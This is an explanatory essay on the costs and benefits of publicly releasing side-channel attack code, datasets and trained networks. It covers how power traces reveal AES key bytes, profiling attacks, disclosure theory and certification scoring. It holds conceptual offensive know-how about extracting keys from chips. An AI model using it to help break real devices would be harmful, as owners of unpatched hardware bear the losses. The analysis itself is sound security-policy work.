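# Open Release of Side-Channel Attack Code and Trained Models: Does It Help Defenders or Attackers More?

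## What a side-channel attack release contains

A side-channel attack recovers a secret, usually a cryptographic key, from physical traces of a device's computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the radio waves it emits. It targets the machine that runs the cipher rather than the cipher's mathematics. *Hacker's guide to deep-learning side-channel attacks*, an introduction by a Google security researcher, dates the idea to 1943, when an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory jumped whenever someone encrypted a message on a teletype machine. The academic field took off in 1996, when the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to recover private keys by timing computations. Three years later he popularised attacks based on power consumption.

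Researchers publish side-channel attacks so that others can check them and build defences. Many also publish recordings, code and, more recently, trained neural networks for carrying out the attacks. Whether these extras help defenders more than attackers depends a good deal on what the release contains.

### How power use gives away a key

An electricity meter exists only to bill a household, but its readings can also show someone outside what the people inside are doing. A short jump at seven in the morning probably comes from the kettle, and a long plateau in the evening from the oven.

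A chip's power use during encryption can reveal information about the data it is handling. Data move through the chip as bits on shared wires, and switching a wire from 0 to 1 takes a little charge. Colin O'Flynn, then a doctoral student at Dalhousie University, explained in the Communications of the ACM article *Secure-System Designers Strive to STEM Data Leaks* (about 2014) that if the chip draws more power at one instant than at another, it is probably setting more bits to 1. An attacker who records the power use during one encryption gets a *trace*, a graph with thousands of points, some of which depend on the key.

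The attack is dangerous because it lets the attacker work on the key in pieces. AES, the standard cipher in bank cards, phones and wireless links, commonly uses a 16-byte key. Trying every key would take 2¹²⁸ guesses, a 39-digit number. But each byte has only 256 possible values and leaves its own mark in the traces, so the attacker can test the bytes one at a time, with 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses in all.

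Designers defend against these attacks with *countermeasures*, changes to the hardware or software that hide or randomise the leakage. The best-known is masking. The chip combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number before computing, so its power use no longer follows the value itself. Other countermeasures add random delays so that traces do not line up. These measures raise the number of traces an attacker needs. Chris Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, who worked on making such attacks more efficient, told Communications of the ACM that a countermeasure "can only delay the process".

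### Why a trained attack is a file

The strongest attacks are *profiling attacks*. Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, define these as attacks that use open samples similar to the target (same chip, same code) whose secret key the attacker knows. The attacker first records many traces on such a sample. Because the key is known, a neural network can learn from these traces which patterns go with which byte values. The attacker then records traces from the victim's device, where the key is unknown, and feeds them to the network. For each trace, the network returns a probability for each of the 256 candidate byte values. One trace may reveal little, so the attacker combines the probabilities over many traces until one candidate stands out. Researchers grade the result by the *rank* of the true byte, which is the number of wrong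 candidates that still score above it. A rank of zero means the attack has recovered the byte.

A network stores what it learns in its weights, which are numbers. Gammell and Roy (2026), in *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, released attack networks with 16 to 28 million weights, or roughly 60 to 110 megabytes at ordinary precision. Anyone can copy such a file and load it without repeating the first phase.

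The file's weights are also specific to the leakage of one kind of chip running one program, measured with one set-up. Even two chips of the same type differ slightly because of manufacturing tolerances, so *Hacker's guide to deep-learning side-channel attacks* recommends testing a model on a different chip from the one that supplied the training traces. Researchers use *portability* to mean how well a model works after such a change, and much of the argument about releasing weights depends on it.

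### The ladder of release

An *artefact* is anything researchers release with a paper beyond its text. In order, the main steps are measurements, code, trained weights, hardware designs and a ready-made tool. Teams sometimes skip steps, for example by publishing code without data. Each artefact saves anyone reproducing the attack a particular piece of work.

A paper alone gives the reader the idea and the knowledge that it works, but it may leave out many of the details needed to reproduce the attack. In *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis*, Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018) complained that earlier researchers had often kept their network settings secret and discussed only the main design principles, so nobody could reproduce the results. A reader without those settings needs a laboratory, the skill to write the software and the patience to search for settings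 that work.

Released measurements, or traces, remove the need for a laboratory. According to the Google guide, its team usually collects more than a million traces, which can take several days, and its largest datasets exceed a terabyte. O'Flynn's project page, *ChipWhisperer*, puts the price of comparable commercial equipment at upwards of $30,000. Anyone who downloads the traces avoids this time and expense, but gets only the leakage of the chip that somebody else chose to measure.

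Released code saves an attacker the programming and reduces the skill needed. In *Give Me 5 Minutes*, Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert (2021) used an open-source library of well-known statistical techniques to profile a public dataset of measurements and recover its full AES key from a single trace, all in under five minutes. The target was easy, though, and the three are experts. Outsiders have a harder time. *SoK*, a review of deep-learning attacks by Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025), found that fully reproducing published work is difficult and requires a careful experimental set-up.

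Trained weights are the attack in finished form, but how much work they save depends on what else is in the package. Gammell and Roy released code, training recipes and weights together, and a training run with their recommended settings takes between 0.36 and 3.34 hours on one professional graphics card. The weights therefore save a few hours at most for a user who already has the recipe and the traces. A user without the recipe also avoids the search for good settings, which can take far longer. The benchmarks for one early set of public attack networks took about twelve days on three graphics cards. Weights save the most work when the training traces are private, because the user could not otherwise benefit from those measurements.

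Withholding the weights therefore protects little if the training material is public. *I Know What You Said* (2025), for example, presents an attack that recovers text from a language model running on someone's own computer by monitoring the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. It is one of the *microarchitectural* attacks, which run entirely in software. The researchers released their traces, their source code and the weights of one fine-tuned model. They could not share the weights of a second model, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because of proprietary restrictions, so they published the training data and scripts needed to reproduce it.

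Hardware designs and ready-made tools help users measure a physical device. ChipWhisperer, which O'Flynn developed with his colleague Zhizhang Chen around 2014, provides both. It is an open-source platform that measures power use and can also inject faults, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes a useful error. O'Flynn published the circuit-board files, the software and hours of tutorials, and people in countries where importing boards is difficult have thanked him because they could have them made locally. He reckoned that the few researchers who modify the design would save "months to years of work". Everybody else mostly saves money, since one board in the family cost $90. O'Flynn said he wanted every designer who uses encryption to be able to attack their own product and understand the consequences.

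A cheap board is not enough to carry out an attack, because even the most complete kind of release requires some skill from the user. The magazine article that reported the board's price called the attack "by no means an automated process", and O'Flynn stressed in it that the user has to understand the theory.

### The main public releases

ChipWhisperer made the measurement setup open. Four years later, ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, and CEA, a large public research body, did the same for data with *ASCAD* (2018). Their release contains electromagnetic recordings of a chip running AES, split into 50,000 traces for training and 10,000 for testing, together with scripts and six trained networks. ANSSI and CEA put all of it in the public domain. They modelled the database on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that a generation of machine-learning researchers used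 to compare methods, and wrote that the main purpose of sharing was "to explore and evaluate new models". Prouff and colleagues, whose paper introduced the database, gave reproducibility as the reason.

In the French certification scheme, independent laboratories test a chip's security claims and ANSSI issues the certificate, so the agency benefits when evaluators know the best attacks. ANSSI now also lists a harder target, ASCADv2, with power traces from 800,000 encryptions on a more modern microcontroller that combines masking with a random reordering of operations.

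Google's contribution started as teaching material. Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues introduced *SCAAML*, short for "side channel attacks assisted with machine learning", at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2019. It combines a software framework with a tutorial that includes code, a dataset and trained models. The accompanying guide says that the team develops attacks and countermeasures to help build more secure hardware, and that a worked example is the best way to start learning the subject. The tutorial attacks an AES program without countermeasures, and the published model needs no more than four traces to recover a key. Google's *SCAAML AES side-channel attacks tutorial* now describes that first code as archived and warns that it may need an old version of its underlying software. In September 2024 the team added GPAM, a general model that can attack several algorithms, and large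 datasets from protected hardware.

Ledger, a company that sells hardware wallets, has released two libraries through its security team, the Donjon. Ledger's *Lascar* (2019) announced a general toolkit for side-channel analysis, from cleaning up traces to running the attack. The company argued that published attacks should be reproducible, like any scientific work, and observed that every team maintains its own tools but very few share them. The repository, which Ledger (2018) opened in October 2018, had 403 stars and 61 copies by other users in March 2026. Ledger's *SCADL* (2024) followed on 16 December 2024 with recent deep-learning methods, aimed at students, security researchers and evaluation laboratories. Its tutorials build on other releases, using ASCAD and traces from a ChipWhisperer board.

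Ledger has a commercial reason to want its own products tested hard, and in *Inside the Donjon* it also makes a general promise to release attack tooling "that moves the security community forward". None of these publishers mentioned misuse when giving their reasons. More recent academic work does address it briefly. *SLAC* (2026), an attack on the cache that Apple's processors and graphics units share, includes an ethics statement. In it, the researchers weigh public benefit against misuse and conclude that others need the techniques and tools to verify the flaw and build defences. Reviewers have also begun to treat missing code or materials as a flaw. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of microarchitectural research, lists this alongside missing sample counts.

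### What ASCAD does for a stranger, and a bank card

ASCAD is the best example of what a download makes possible, because it has four of the rungs (paper, measurements, code and weights) and is open to everyone. With the 4.2-gigabyte package, an ordinary computer and free software, anyone can run the test script and watch the rank of the true key byte fall as the networks process more traces. They can then train new networks, on a gaming graphics card if need be, and compare them with published results. None of this requires a probe, an oscilloscope or a chip. Researchers use ASCAD heavily, and Aisylab, a group at Delft University of Technology, issues its own datasets in ASCAD's format.

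A thief with a stolen bank card has much less to work with than a user of this database. The recordings come from a test chipcard with a small general-purpose microcontroller, running AES code that ANSSI staff wrote. Benadjila, Lomné and colleagues, in *Secure AES128 for ATMega8515*, released that code "for research and pedagogical purposes only" and called the card a realistic target for side-channel attacks. That description fits the card's shape and software masking, but ANSSI and CEA had activated no specific hardware countermeasure on the chip. They also did part of the attacker's work in advance by cutting each trace from 100,000 points to the 700 around the operation that leaks.

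A bank card normally holds a *secure element*, a small chip built and certified to keep keys secret even from someone who holds it. Its circuits, code and protections all differ from those of the test card, so there is no reason to expect ASCAD's networks to do better than chance on its traces. To build a network that did, the thief would have to repeat the first phase on a sample of the same chip with a known key, and would need a measuring bench and a way around the protections. Some devices also count suspicious uses and wipe their keys after too many.

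A thief can practice on ASCAD, learn how masking fails, and then know what to look for in other devices, some of which may be easier to attack than a bank card. CEA-Leti's demonstration kit *LOKI* is meant to show how quick and easy it is to extract unprotected data from commercial components. Evaluators and chip designers get the same practice from ASCAD, and they have legitimate access to the samples and known keys that the thief lacks.

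### Who gains from each rung

A release like this, which can serve both defence and attack, is called *dual use*. In security, an established way to handle dual-use findings is *coordinated disclosure*, in which researchers tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish after an agreed delay, called the *embargo*. *I Know What You Said* describes reporting its findings to the developers of the affected software and ongoing work with them on mitigations.

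Coordinated disclosure sets when a finding is published, but not how much is released with it. It also fits some releases badly. ASCAD exposed no vendor's product, so there was nobody to warn, and a flaw in a chip already in use may still have no fix when an embargo ends. In practice, researchers decide separately how much to release, and often choose a *proof of concept*, which is code that shows an attack works. A proof of concept sits on the code rung of the ladder and can be anything from a script that runs only on the researchers' own traces to something close to a product.

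Whether a release helps defenders or attackers more depends on who gains from each addition to the paper, and the answer may differ from one addition to the next. Peter Ateshian, a researcher at the Dutch security company Riscure, told Communications of the ACM that pirates will spend up to about $10 million on cracking a new set-top box chip. A $90 board and a few saved hours of training make little difference to pirates with that budget. They may make a large difference to a small device maker that has never tested a product for leakage, and to a hobbyist thief who could not have carried out the attack from the paper alone.

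## Theories of when publication helps defenders

Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity", while a military slogan warns that "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, argued in a 2004 article that each slogan is good advice in some situations and misleading in others. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the article.

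### Secrecy works best the first time

Swire classifies a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The programmers are right to favor publishing when it mainly helps defenders, and the soldiers are right to favor secrecy when it mainly helps attackers. Swire calls the case information sharing when a disclosure helps both sides a lot, and public domain when it helps both only a little. A paper about a new leak in a chip already on sale is information sharing, because attackers and the manufacturer both learn from it. ASCAD's networks for a test card are closer to the public domain.

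An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains why the soldiers' advice applies poorly to computers. Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves. It may catch a trespasser once, but afterwards the trespasser's friends will walk around it. Secrecy therefore loses its value when attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and tell one another. Attackers can do all of this with mass-market software. Suppose a designer puts traps on eleven of the twelve routes into a program, so that a wrong step freezes it for good. Somebody with a single copy will probably fail, but somebody who can get many copies can keep trying until they find the safe route.

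A profiling attack combines the two situations. In the first phase, the attacker can ruin as many sample chips as the budget allows, and hiding the design only delays this work as long as samples with a known key are on sale. In the second phase, the attacker has only the victim's stolen card, and may not have it for long. A counter that wipes the card's keys after too many uses works like Swire's pit.

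Swire debated a version of this argument with Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, on the Full Disclosure mailing list. They disagreed about whether an attacker can run a program as often as necessary and so never needs a second copy. Swire argued that attackers do not always have that access, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's system. For side channels, both men have a point, but about different phases of the attack. Trained weights matter because they let a thief attack the victim's device without having to practice first.

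### Why openness might change nothing

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved that under standard assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, even though it makes flaws easier to find. Publishing source code is one way to open a system. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* bases the argument on a model that engineers use to predict software failures.

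Take a large program with many bugs. Some show up quickly in testing and others almost never do. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Now hide the source code, so that every bug takes λ times as long to find. An attacker hits the remaining bugs λ times less often, which looks like a gain for secrecy. But if the defender's testers also had to work without the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel:

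failure rate = K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t

The proof assumes that a program has enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent of one another, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson was mainly interested in how the real world departs from these assumptions, and side-channel leakage departs from most of them.

Flaws are often related, so publishing one can help researchers find others. The cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had taken much notice of them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and by Anderson's account the technology became largely ineffective. A successful attack on one masked chip can likewise point researchers towards other chips that use the same masking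 scheme.

Repairs also come late. Anderson recalled giving a vendor a grace period before publication, which the company used up arguing about which department was to blame. He thought little might get done without the threat of eventual disclosure. Smart cards are especially awkward because one firm designs the card, another makes it, and others supply the operating system, the cryptographic library and the countermeasures against power analysis. Many of these firms try to push liability onto someone else, and Anderson argued that secret designs make this easier.

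Other departures from the ideal favour the attacker. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing on average to appear. The system fails about once every thousand hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to find a bug. A defender who tests for a million hours has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having found the same bug. Anderson reports that the security researcher Eric Rescorla inferred from this kind of reasoning that publishing and fixing flaws may do net harm, because patched software gets hardly any safer while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack.

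Anderson's theorem is about the search for flaws, so it applies most directly to publishing a chip's design or source code. Trained attack weights do little to help anyone find flaws. They reduce the work needed to exploit a known flaw, and the proof gives no reason to think that defenders benefit equally from that reduction.

### Five factors, applied to a paper, code and weights

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more in a particular case. Shevlane and Dafoe took the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of war, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They worried that AI researchers had copied their publication habits from people who report software flaws. Disclosure often works well for software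 because a patch may take only weeks, usually removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically, but other fields lack those advantages.

Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, which was the main reason for releasing ASCAD.

*Counterfactual possession* is the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. The higher it is, the less the publication changes for that person, whether attacker or defender. Attackers can discover things themselves or learn them from each other. A paper that reports a new weakness in a particular chip may be news to everyone, including the manufacturer. A competent attacker could write code for a well-known statistical technique, but a small device maker that has never thought about leakage probably would not. For weights,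 counterfactual possession depends on whether the training traces are public. If they are private, outsiders may have no other way to get an equivalent network, but the chip's manufacturer can train its own because it has plenty of samples and can set the keys. Publishing weights trained on private traces from a product in use may therefore give attackers something new and the manufacturer very little.

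Shevlane and Dafoe exclude two arguments from the calculation, that another group will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory used the others as an excuse, all of them would publish, even when they would all have preferred that nobody did. This is a good rule for a conference or a funder, whose decision applies to many people. It is harder to accept for material that is already public. No policy can recall ASCAD, and one more network trained on it gives thieves almost nothing, whatever the rest of the field decides.

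The *capacity to absorb and apply* knowledge covers whether people will read and understand a release, how much else they need before they can use it, and whether defensive knowledge converts into attacks or the reverse. A paper takes the most skill to use. Code takes less and can be adapted, so a company can test its own product with it and a thief can use it to attack someone else's. Trained weights take the least skill where they transfer to the target device, but they are also the least useful for defence, because they only confirm a leak that the paper already reported. Physical attacks require equipment whichever of these is released, whereas microarchitectural attacks come much closer to working straight from the download.

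Publication adds little for very capable attackers, who would have found the method anyway, or for incapable ones, who cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe put the greatest effect in a "Goldilocks zone" between them, among people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. An original insight helps strong teams that had just missed it, while code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that weights help people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

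That last point needs changing for side channels, where training takes little compute but a suitable chip with a known key may be hard to get. Published weights most help an attacker who has a victim's device and a measuring bench but no such chip to train on. There may be few such attackers. A student with a bench and a stolen device is one, but a pirate group with millions to spend could probably buy or steal the chips.

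The remaining factors concern only the defence. One is *how many people can look for a fix* after a release. A paper alerts specialists who already have a laboratory. Traces and code also bring in people without one, as ASCAD did. Model weights provide a baseline for comparison but probably bring in few extra people.

The next factor is whether *an effective fix exists*. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the weakness is part of a system's foundations or could be removed by a superficial change, and whether defenders can detect an attack. Power leakage is close to the foundations, and countermeasures mostly delay an attack, however much the researchers release. But rewriting the program in a way that alters its leakage may make a published set of weights useless, while the method in the paper still works after retraining.

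The last factor is *how hard it is to spread the fix*. A website's owner can repair it in one place. Updating software on millions of machines is harder, and replacing physical hardware, such as the master-key locks Shevlane and Dafoe mention, is harder still. The difficulty is the same whether researchers publish a paper, code or weights, but they can release these at different times. They can publish the paper first to raise the alarm, then release the weights once most devices have the fix, or never release them.

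### A worked example with invented figures

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model semi-mathematical, because it ranks effects as high or low and puts no numbers on them. Shevlane and Dafoe give no numbers either. A small formula shows how the factors work together:

change in expected loss = N × V × [(1 − f) × a + f × b − c] − G

Here N is the number of devices in use, V is the loss when an attacker breaks one, and f is the share of devices that receive a fix. The chance that attackers break a given device is c if nobody publishes. After publication, it is a for a device without the fix and b for one with it. G is the losses that publication prevents on products not yet built. A positive result means that publication does harm.

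All the figures that follow are invented. The example has a million devices and a loss of $200 for each one broken, with c at 0.2%, a at 0.6% and b at 0.1%. G is zero for now.

| Share of devices fixed | Devices broken without publication | Devices broken after publication | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000 | 1,500 | $100,000 lower |
| 80% | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |
| 10% | 2,000 | 5,500 | $700,000 higher |

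In this example, publication prevents 500 attacks if 90% of devices get the fix, but causes 3,500 if 10% do. It breaks even when the share of devices with the fix is (a − c)/(a − b), where a and b are the attack rates after publication on devices without and with the fix, and c is the attack rate without publication. Here that share is 80%. If most attackers already had the attack, so that c was 0.5%, publication would reduce attacks once more than 20% of devices had the fix. Rescorla worries that b is hardly lower than c. If they are equal, the break-even share is 100%, and publication cannot reduce attacks on existing devices.

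The effect of each artefact should be calculated separately. Suppose that adding weights to the paper and code raises a from 0.6% to 0.7% and changes nothing else. With 90% of devices fixed, attackers break 1,600 devices instead of 1,500. The whole release is still better than publishing nothing, but the weights add $20,000 in losses. They would make up for this only if they also raised the fixed share to about 92%, for instance by persuading a reluctant vendor that the threat was real. If only 10% of devices were fixed to begin with, the weights would have to raise that share to 25%.

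In practice f starts near zero and rises as the fix spreads. An embargo helps by giving f time to rise before the attack becomes public, but it does nothing for devices that will never get a fix.

### Designing for the strongest attacker

François-Xavier Standaert, a cryptographer at UCLouvain in Belgium, wants the industry to stop relying on secret designs. In *Improving the Design and Evaluation of Cryptographic Implementations against Leakage* (2022), he traces the habit to the first side-channel attacks, which surprised companies. They had no good formal defence, so they combined countermeasures with some obscurity. Certification schemes then tried to judge whether a product was secure against a "practical" attacker, and some of them give credit for a secret design.

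Standaert objects that practicality is a matter of opinion and changes over time. He prefers a worst-case attacker. The evaluator limits this attacker's measurements and computing power, but otherwise assumes that the attacker knows everything about the implementation. Designers can build proofs on these limits because they are numbers, but cannot build proofs on the secrecy of a design.

Publication may also have a practical benefit, because restricting what evaluators know can create a "false sense of security", as Standaert warned in the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Evaluating and Designing against Side-Channel Leakage*. ANSSI's protected AES code, which the agency published to stimulate research, shows how this might happen. A preliminary test of up to 100,000 measurements detected no dependence on the data. Bronchain and Standaert, in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits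 of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, used the open code to analyze the countermeasures and found a clear gap between what that test had detected and what an advanced attack could achieve. A laboratory without the source code might have stopped at the test's reassuring result.

Masure notes in the lecture slides *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* that industry grades a chip against the best attacks known when it goes on sale, with some margin, and that nobody knows how much later attacks will reduce that margin. A proof would guarantee a minimum level of security against any later attack, as long as its assumptions about the hardware held.

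If a product met Standaert's standard, publishing an attack method would hardly matter to its owners, because the design would already assume that attackers had it. In the formula, a would be close to c. But most devices already in use were not built this way, and many cannot be changed. A company can correct leaky software with an update if the device accepts updates, but a bank can repair a flaw in a card's circuits only by issuing a new card. In *Towards an Open Approach to Secure Cryptographic Implementations*, Standaert expects openness to improve security and efficiency "in the long term". That gain belongs in G, which may well be large, but it goes to future customers while current owners bear the risk.

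Standaert's proposal partly avoids this conflict. He wants open designs realistic enough to serve as research targets, so that researchers no longer have to break products in use to show that their work matters. An attack on such a design puts no customer at risk, so publishing everything about it, including the weights, is easy to justify. His argument gives much less support to releasing weights trained on a product in use.

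### Open AI models and slow defenders

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4 that others can adapt to many tasks. It accepted that open release usually favours defence in ordinary software, but tentatively concluded that it leans more towards attack for AI models. Anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safety filters and retrain the model for harmful purposes. Developers understand these models poorly, so fixes are slow and incomplete. They also cannot make users install a fix or take back the weights after release.

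Only some of these arguments apply to trained attack models. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released openly in 2023, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while answering a 750-word prompt cost a few cents at most. Downloading the model therefore saves millions of dollars. Side-channel networks have no such gap between the costs of training and use, and no safety filters to remove. The arguments about irreversibility and fixes that never arrive do apply, though the second applies for a different reason. Some users of an AI model refuse a safety update that would block something they want to do, whereas the owner of a leaky card would accept a fix but may have no way to install one.

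More recent work has questioned whether defenders act on what they learn. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from a 2019 model by Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel. In that model, extra spending by both sides helps attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high, because a fixed system has a limited number of holes and a determined defender can eventually close them. Murphy and Stone point out that many companies never invest that much, citing a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They write about company networks, but the same doubt applies to device makers, since a cheap measuring board and free code help a small manufacturer only if it assigns someone to use them.

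Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make attacks cheaper and to shorten the time needed to turn a flaw into working code. If they are right, withholding code will protect less, because more attackers will be able to rebuild it from the paper. Devices without a fix will also face more attackers, whether or not anyone releases the code. Neither change gives attackers traces from a chip that only its manufacturer can sample with a known key, so private measurements and the weights trained on them would stay scarce for longer than code.

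## How certification schemes score the cost of an attack

The main objection to releasing attack code and trained models is that they make attacks easier. The smartcard industry scores this difficulty when it certifies secure chips. Before a chip gets a certificate, an accredited laboratory attacks it and gives each successful attack points for the time, skill and equipment it needs. The total is called the *attack potential*, and the chip's rating depends on the attack with the lowest total.

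The European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They are part of the EU certification scheme that applies the Common Criteria, an international evaluation standard. ENISA circulated version 2 as a draft in February 2025. Its web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the version that applies.

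### Six factors and two phases

Evaluators score an attack in two phases. *Identification* is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product. *Exploitation* is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product. Evaluators assign separate points in each phase for the same factors, except that open samples count only in identification.

| Factor | Levels, with points for identification / exploitation |
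|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0, a day 1/3, a week 2/4, a month 3/6; over a month 5/8, over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5, "critical+" 9 in identification |
| Access to samples | under 10 chips 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
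| Equipment | none 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples | public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 |

Knowledge of the target is the design information that the attack requires, and it scores more points the more closely the manufacturer guards it. Evaluators grade equipment mainly by price, from standard (up to €10,000) to bespoke (over €200,000). Open samples are special chips on which the evaluator can run test software or bypass protections, and ENISA treats chips with known secret keys in much the same way. A profiling attack needs a chip like these for its learning phase.

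Evaluators add up the points from both phases. If the lowest total is 16 to 20, the chip withstands attackers with Basic potential. A lowest total of 21 to 24 corresponds to Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 to Moderate, and 31 or more to High. A chip with a lowest total below 16 gets no rating.

### Where publication enters the score

ENISA's example of the exploitation phase is an attack carried out "once a script is published on the Internet". Evaluators must assume that the first attacker writes step-by-step instructions and that somebody else then uses them. ENISA calls this the worst case and concedes that rival criminal groups may not share their work. Half of every score is therefore an estimate of how difficult the attack is once it is public. In the other half, the chip still gets credit for how hard the attack was to find.

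Under the definitions of expertise, an attack scores more points if the attacker must implement it from a paper than if good code is available. ENISA counts someone who can implement a newly published attack from a paper as an expert, which adds 5 points in identification. Someone who can follow an available procedure, with any adjustments spelled out as in a user manual, counts as proficient, which adds 2. Adapting a complex attack to a particular product or countermeasure also requires an expert, even if the original code is public.

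ENISA tells laboratories to disregard the advantage of their own tools, which are often excellent, because the score should reflect how difficult the attack is for outsiders. A laboratory's private tool therefore doesn't affect the score, but publishing the same tool can lower it. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the industry document that ENISA adapted, certification bodies also decide when an attack is "mature". From then on, evaluators award no points for the time and expertise that went into developing it. Publication probably leads certification bodies to declare an attack mature sooner.

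### One attack, scored before and after release

GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, publishes worked examples for PSA Certified, a scheme for chips in internet-connected devices. The scheme takes its points from the smartcard tables. In one example from *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a template attack on AES scores 23 points, 11 for identification and 12 for exploitation. Template attacks are profiling attacks that use classical statistics, whereas newer ones use a neural network.

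If researchers publish well-documented scripts for this attack, a proficient person can now do the identification work, which lowers the score by 3 points. If they also publish a trained model that works on this type of chip, the user no longer has to record training traces and might get the attack running within a week instead of a month, which lowers the score by one more point.

| Factor | GlobalPlatform's score | Scripts public | Scripts and matching model public |
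|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Identification: expertise | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Identification: equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exploitation: time | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploitation: equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 19 |
| Band | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | Basic |

The remaining factors score zero throughout. The exploitation points stay the same because evaluators already assume that the second attacker has everything the first one prepared. In a profiling attack, this includes the trained model, because ENISA counts training as part of the identification phase. The second attacker still needs a high-end oscilloscope and, by GlobalPlatform's estimate, up to a month to record and analyse traces.

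The scripts alone are enough to lower the template attack by one band. This matters in PSA Certified, where a Level 3 chip must resist every attack that scores 20 or less. The attack's score fell from 23 to 20, so a new chip vulnerable to it would now fail a Level 3 evaluation. This protects future buyers but not the owners of chips that passed earlier.

The result depends heavily on the expertise score. If the scripts need adapting to the chip's countermeasures, the attack still requires an expert, and the total with a public model is 22, which is still Enhanced-Basic. If publication instead removed all the identification points for time and expertise, the total would be 15, just below the lowest band. Publishing the scripts and the model changes the score about as much as a change of packaging does. ENISA scores one laser attack at 18 on a bare chip, 21 when the chip sits inside a stacked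 package, and 24 when the maker has glued it to a second chip that it depends on.

A total of 19 may still overstate the difficulty for someone who downloads a working attack. They have little identification left to do, so what remains is mostly the exploitation, which scores 12 points, whatever the laboratory writes in its report. Software attacks leave them much less to do. GlobalPlatform scores a cache attack on AES at 14 points in total and assumes that the attack is "public and ready to be executed" by the exploitation phase. Exploitation then scores 5 points, because a layman can run the attack within a day on standard equipment.

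Cheap open hardware also lowers attack scores. GlobalPlatform counts ChipWhisperer as standard equipment, which adds 3 points over the two phases, compared with 7 for a specialised bench. It scores a power attack using ChipWhisperer at 17, but says better tools could reduce the expertise needed and bring the total below 16. Lowering the expertise rating from expert to proficient would bring it to 14. Hardened chips may still require the more expensive bench.

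### When only the manufacturer can train the model

In the template example, a public model saves only one point because PSA Certified assumes that attackers can get chips before anyone has loaded the keys. Smartcard makers control these chips much more tightly. ENISA awards 2 points if they go to outsiders under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if they go only to organisations that need them, under a specific contract, and 9 if they never leave the developer. Adding these points to the template attack's 23 would give 25, 28 or 32, and 32 is in the High band.

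An attacker with weights trained on the most closely guarded samples would not need the samples themselves. That would remove all 9 points, along with the 4 from the table, and lower the score from 32 (High) to 19 (Basic). Most of the drop comes from the weights rather than the code. This assumes that the weights work on the chips customers hold.

Some chips' ratings could fall even further. ENISA says that profiled attacks are not practical if the attacker cannot carry out the learning phase. If the samples are not public either, and the developer formally declares that ordinary users cannot reach the function the evaluators used on them, the evaluators must rate the attack "not practical", which counts as High however easy the remaining steps are. Public weights would remove the reason for that rating.

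Most people who could train such weights work for manufacturers or laboratories and are bound by contract. An outsider might be able to train them with what ENISA calls a *sibling product*, one already on sale that resembles the target but has fewer protections or more functions. If anyone can buy the sibling but nobody has publicly shown that it can substitute for the guarded sample, ENISA still awards 2 points for the effort of discovering that it can. A paper that names the sibling would remove those points, even if it released no code.

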